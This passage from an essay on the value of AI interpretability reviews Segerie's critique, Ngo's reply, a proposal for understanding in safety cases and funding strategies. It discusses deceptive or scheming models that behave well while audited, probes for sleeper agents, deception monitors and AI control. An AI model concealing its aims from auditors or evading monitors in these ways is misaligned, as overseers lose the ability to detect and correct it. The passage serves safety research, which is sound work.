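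It is also unclear whether the need for interpretability will last. Barez and colleagues accept that better training might prevent some of the failures that now require examining a model's internals, and say that safety researchers haven't agreed on whether this will happen. They expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term.

### Segerie's case against theories of impact

A theory of impact is an account of how some research would lead to a good outcome. Nanda listed 20 of them for interpretability. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, 2023) rejected most of them. Segerie's general complaint was that other methods would probably achieve the goals of interpretability better. For example, he thought a company that discovered deception in one of its models would probably do so with ordinary prompts.

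He especially criticised the idea of making a model safe by listing all its features and looking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns may help a model to plan an attack or to recognise a threat, and the feature alone doesn't show which. He also quoted Evan Hubinger's argument that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when an auditor looks. It might behave well because that is a good strategy while someone is in charge, without considering what it would do otherwise, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Both arguments are strong reasons to doubt that interpretability can rule out hidden aims. They matter much less to someone who only wants leads, and a monitor might still notice when the model's circumstances change.

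Segerie also argued that the field gives false assurance. He said that researchers who understood a small part of a model could easily feel they had it under control, and that companies could use safety research to make risky development look respectable. In a later review of his post, he mentioned a policy memo that reportedly dismissed AI safety advocates by claiming that mechanistic interpretability had been solved. The memo shows that people outside the field can make this mistake, but not how common it is. The charge applies mainly to claims that a model is safe, because a lead that an auditor still has to check offers no assurance.

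Segerie also argued that interpretability research makes AI more capable. The discovery of induction heads had already led to better architectures, which Potts counts as a success. Segerie thought that insights would be easier to use to improve performance than safety, because performance is easier to measure. In his review, he largely withdrew this charge, judging that SAEs, for example, would probably not add much to capabilities even if they became useful. Barez and colleagues have a narrower worry about misuse, that publishing how a model refuses dangerous requests could help attackers write requests that avoid the refusal mechanism. They see this as a reason for careful disclosure, but still favour open research because it lets outsiders find mistakes.

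Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, strongly disagreed in a comment on Segerie's post. He argued that big breakthroughs have uses that nobody can imagine beforehand. Nobody could have described the applications of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical value. Ngo considered interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning and worth pursuing for that reason alone. Segerie wanted people to avoid building dangerous AI instead of building it and then trying to make it safe. Ngo answered that designing safe systems requires understanding what happens inside networks.

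Ngo's examples are all successes, and people tend to forget research that led nowhere. People also had a long time to find uses for electricity, whereas interpretability has only a few years if Amodei's forecast is right. Ngo's reply is a good reason to fund some basic research without a known application, but it gives developers no reason to trust today's explanations. Ngo also agreed with Segerie that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects at one training programme were on interpretability.

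Segerie softened other claims in his review too. He had called auditing for deception with interpretability "out of reach", but he now preferred to say that auditing without it was much simpler. He was surprised by how well the probes worked on sleeper agents. But he still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat more ordinary ones at a practical task on a realistic model. Anthropic's activation describers have since beaten baselines in an audit, but researchers had deliberately misaligned the model being audited.

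### Understanding as part of the decision

Even excellent evidence is of little use if the people deciding on a release don't understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that a written safety case used to be evidence that somebody understood the system, because writing one required understanding. This is becoming less true as companies work faster and use AI to produce documents that sound coherent.

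They propose two additions to a safety case. One, called an Understanding Basis, explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. It covers whether the argument is coherent, rests on evidence, and agrees with what is known from other sources. It also lists what the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls felicitous falsehoods, simplifications that are false but true enough for the purpose. Much of interpretability consists of such simplifications. "This feature represents deception" might be true enough to use in a monitor with known error rates, but not to support a claim that the model never deceives anyone.

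The other addition is a Personal Understanding Statement, in which decision-makers would have to back up their claim to understand the case well enough by showing that they can explain it, reason about it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. They would also record what they don't understand and whether it matters. A manager who approved a model because "the scan found no deception" might have to explain how the probability of deception would change if the scan's detection rate were 20% instead of 70%.

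Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company considering an AI coding agent that might scheme against it, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that the method could be applied to both, and that working out what people needed to understand led to changes in the system and in the safety argument. They designed the tests for decision-makers but didn't try them on anyone, so nobody yet knows whether the tests can distinguish a person who understands a safety case from one who has rehearsed good answers.

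The proposal is about what decision-makers understand, which need not include how a network works in detail. A manager can understand that a coding agent has no access to the robots' safety controls without knowing how the agent computes anything. A company could also fill a safety case with circuit diagrams that the person who signs it can't follow. Barrett and colleagues add that recognising when nobody can understand a very advanced system may be useful in itself. The customers in their robotics scenario would also have benefited from a safety case for the underlying model, which developers don't currently provide.

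### What to fund and what to rely on

How much someone should invest in interpretability depends partly on what they think an explanation of a network is. A realist thinks a trained network contains real mechanisms, which an explanation can describe correctly or incorrectly. A pragmatist values explanations for what people can do with them. A complete sceptic thinks explanations of large networks are stories that nobody can ever confirm.

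The realist has good reason to fund ambitious reverse-engineering, experiments that separate rival explanations, and networks designed to be easier to understand. But a true explanation can exist without anyone having found it. Barez and colleagues describe three teams that tried to explain how small networks had learned operations from a branch of algebra. The first team proposed an explanation, the second argued that it was incomplete and proposed another, and the third found both incomplete. If this can happen when careful researchers study small networks, a realist shouldn't rely on current explanations of a large model to rule anything out.

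A pragmatist should fund methods that beat a baseline on a task connected to safety. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than complex methods. Training one kind of circuit-tracing tool on a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of hours of processor time, and Barez and colleagues advise funders to estimate how much the same resources would improve safety if used elsewhere. The pragmatist can rely on probes and steering under conditions where someone has tested them. Outside those conditions, the pragmatist faces Leo Gao's objection that a method nobody understands may fail unpredictably.

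The sceptic should mainly fund behavioural tests and AI control, which tries to prevent serious harm even from a deceptive model. One commenter on Nanda's post explained that control research relies mostly on facts about what an AI system can't do. Training can teach a model to sound harmless, but it is much less likely to distort these facts. A consistent sceptic can still use a probe, because its error rates don't depend on any explanation. People have used spam filters on the same basis for decades. The sceptic should also fund attempts to refute interpretability claims, since other people will rely on those claims.

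All three should be wary when a tool finds nothing, but they might react differently to an alarm. Suppose a model has passed every behavioural test, but a readout suggests that it is concealing something. The realist would want to trace the mechanism. The pragmatist would suppress the signal and rerun the tests to see whether the model's behaviour changed. The sceptic would test the model in new situations where deception might show, and would be tempted to dismiss the readout if none did. With the figures used earlier, that would be a mistake unless the new tests were good, because an alarm from even the tool that caught only 20% of deceptive models raised the probability of deception from 10% to 31%.
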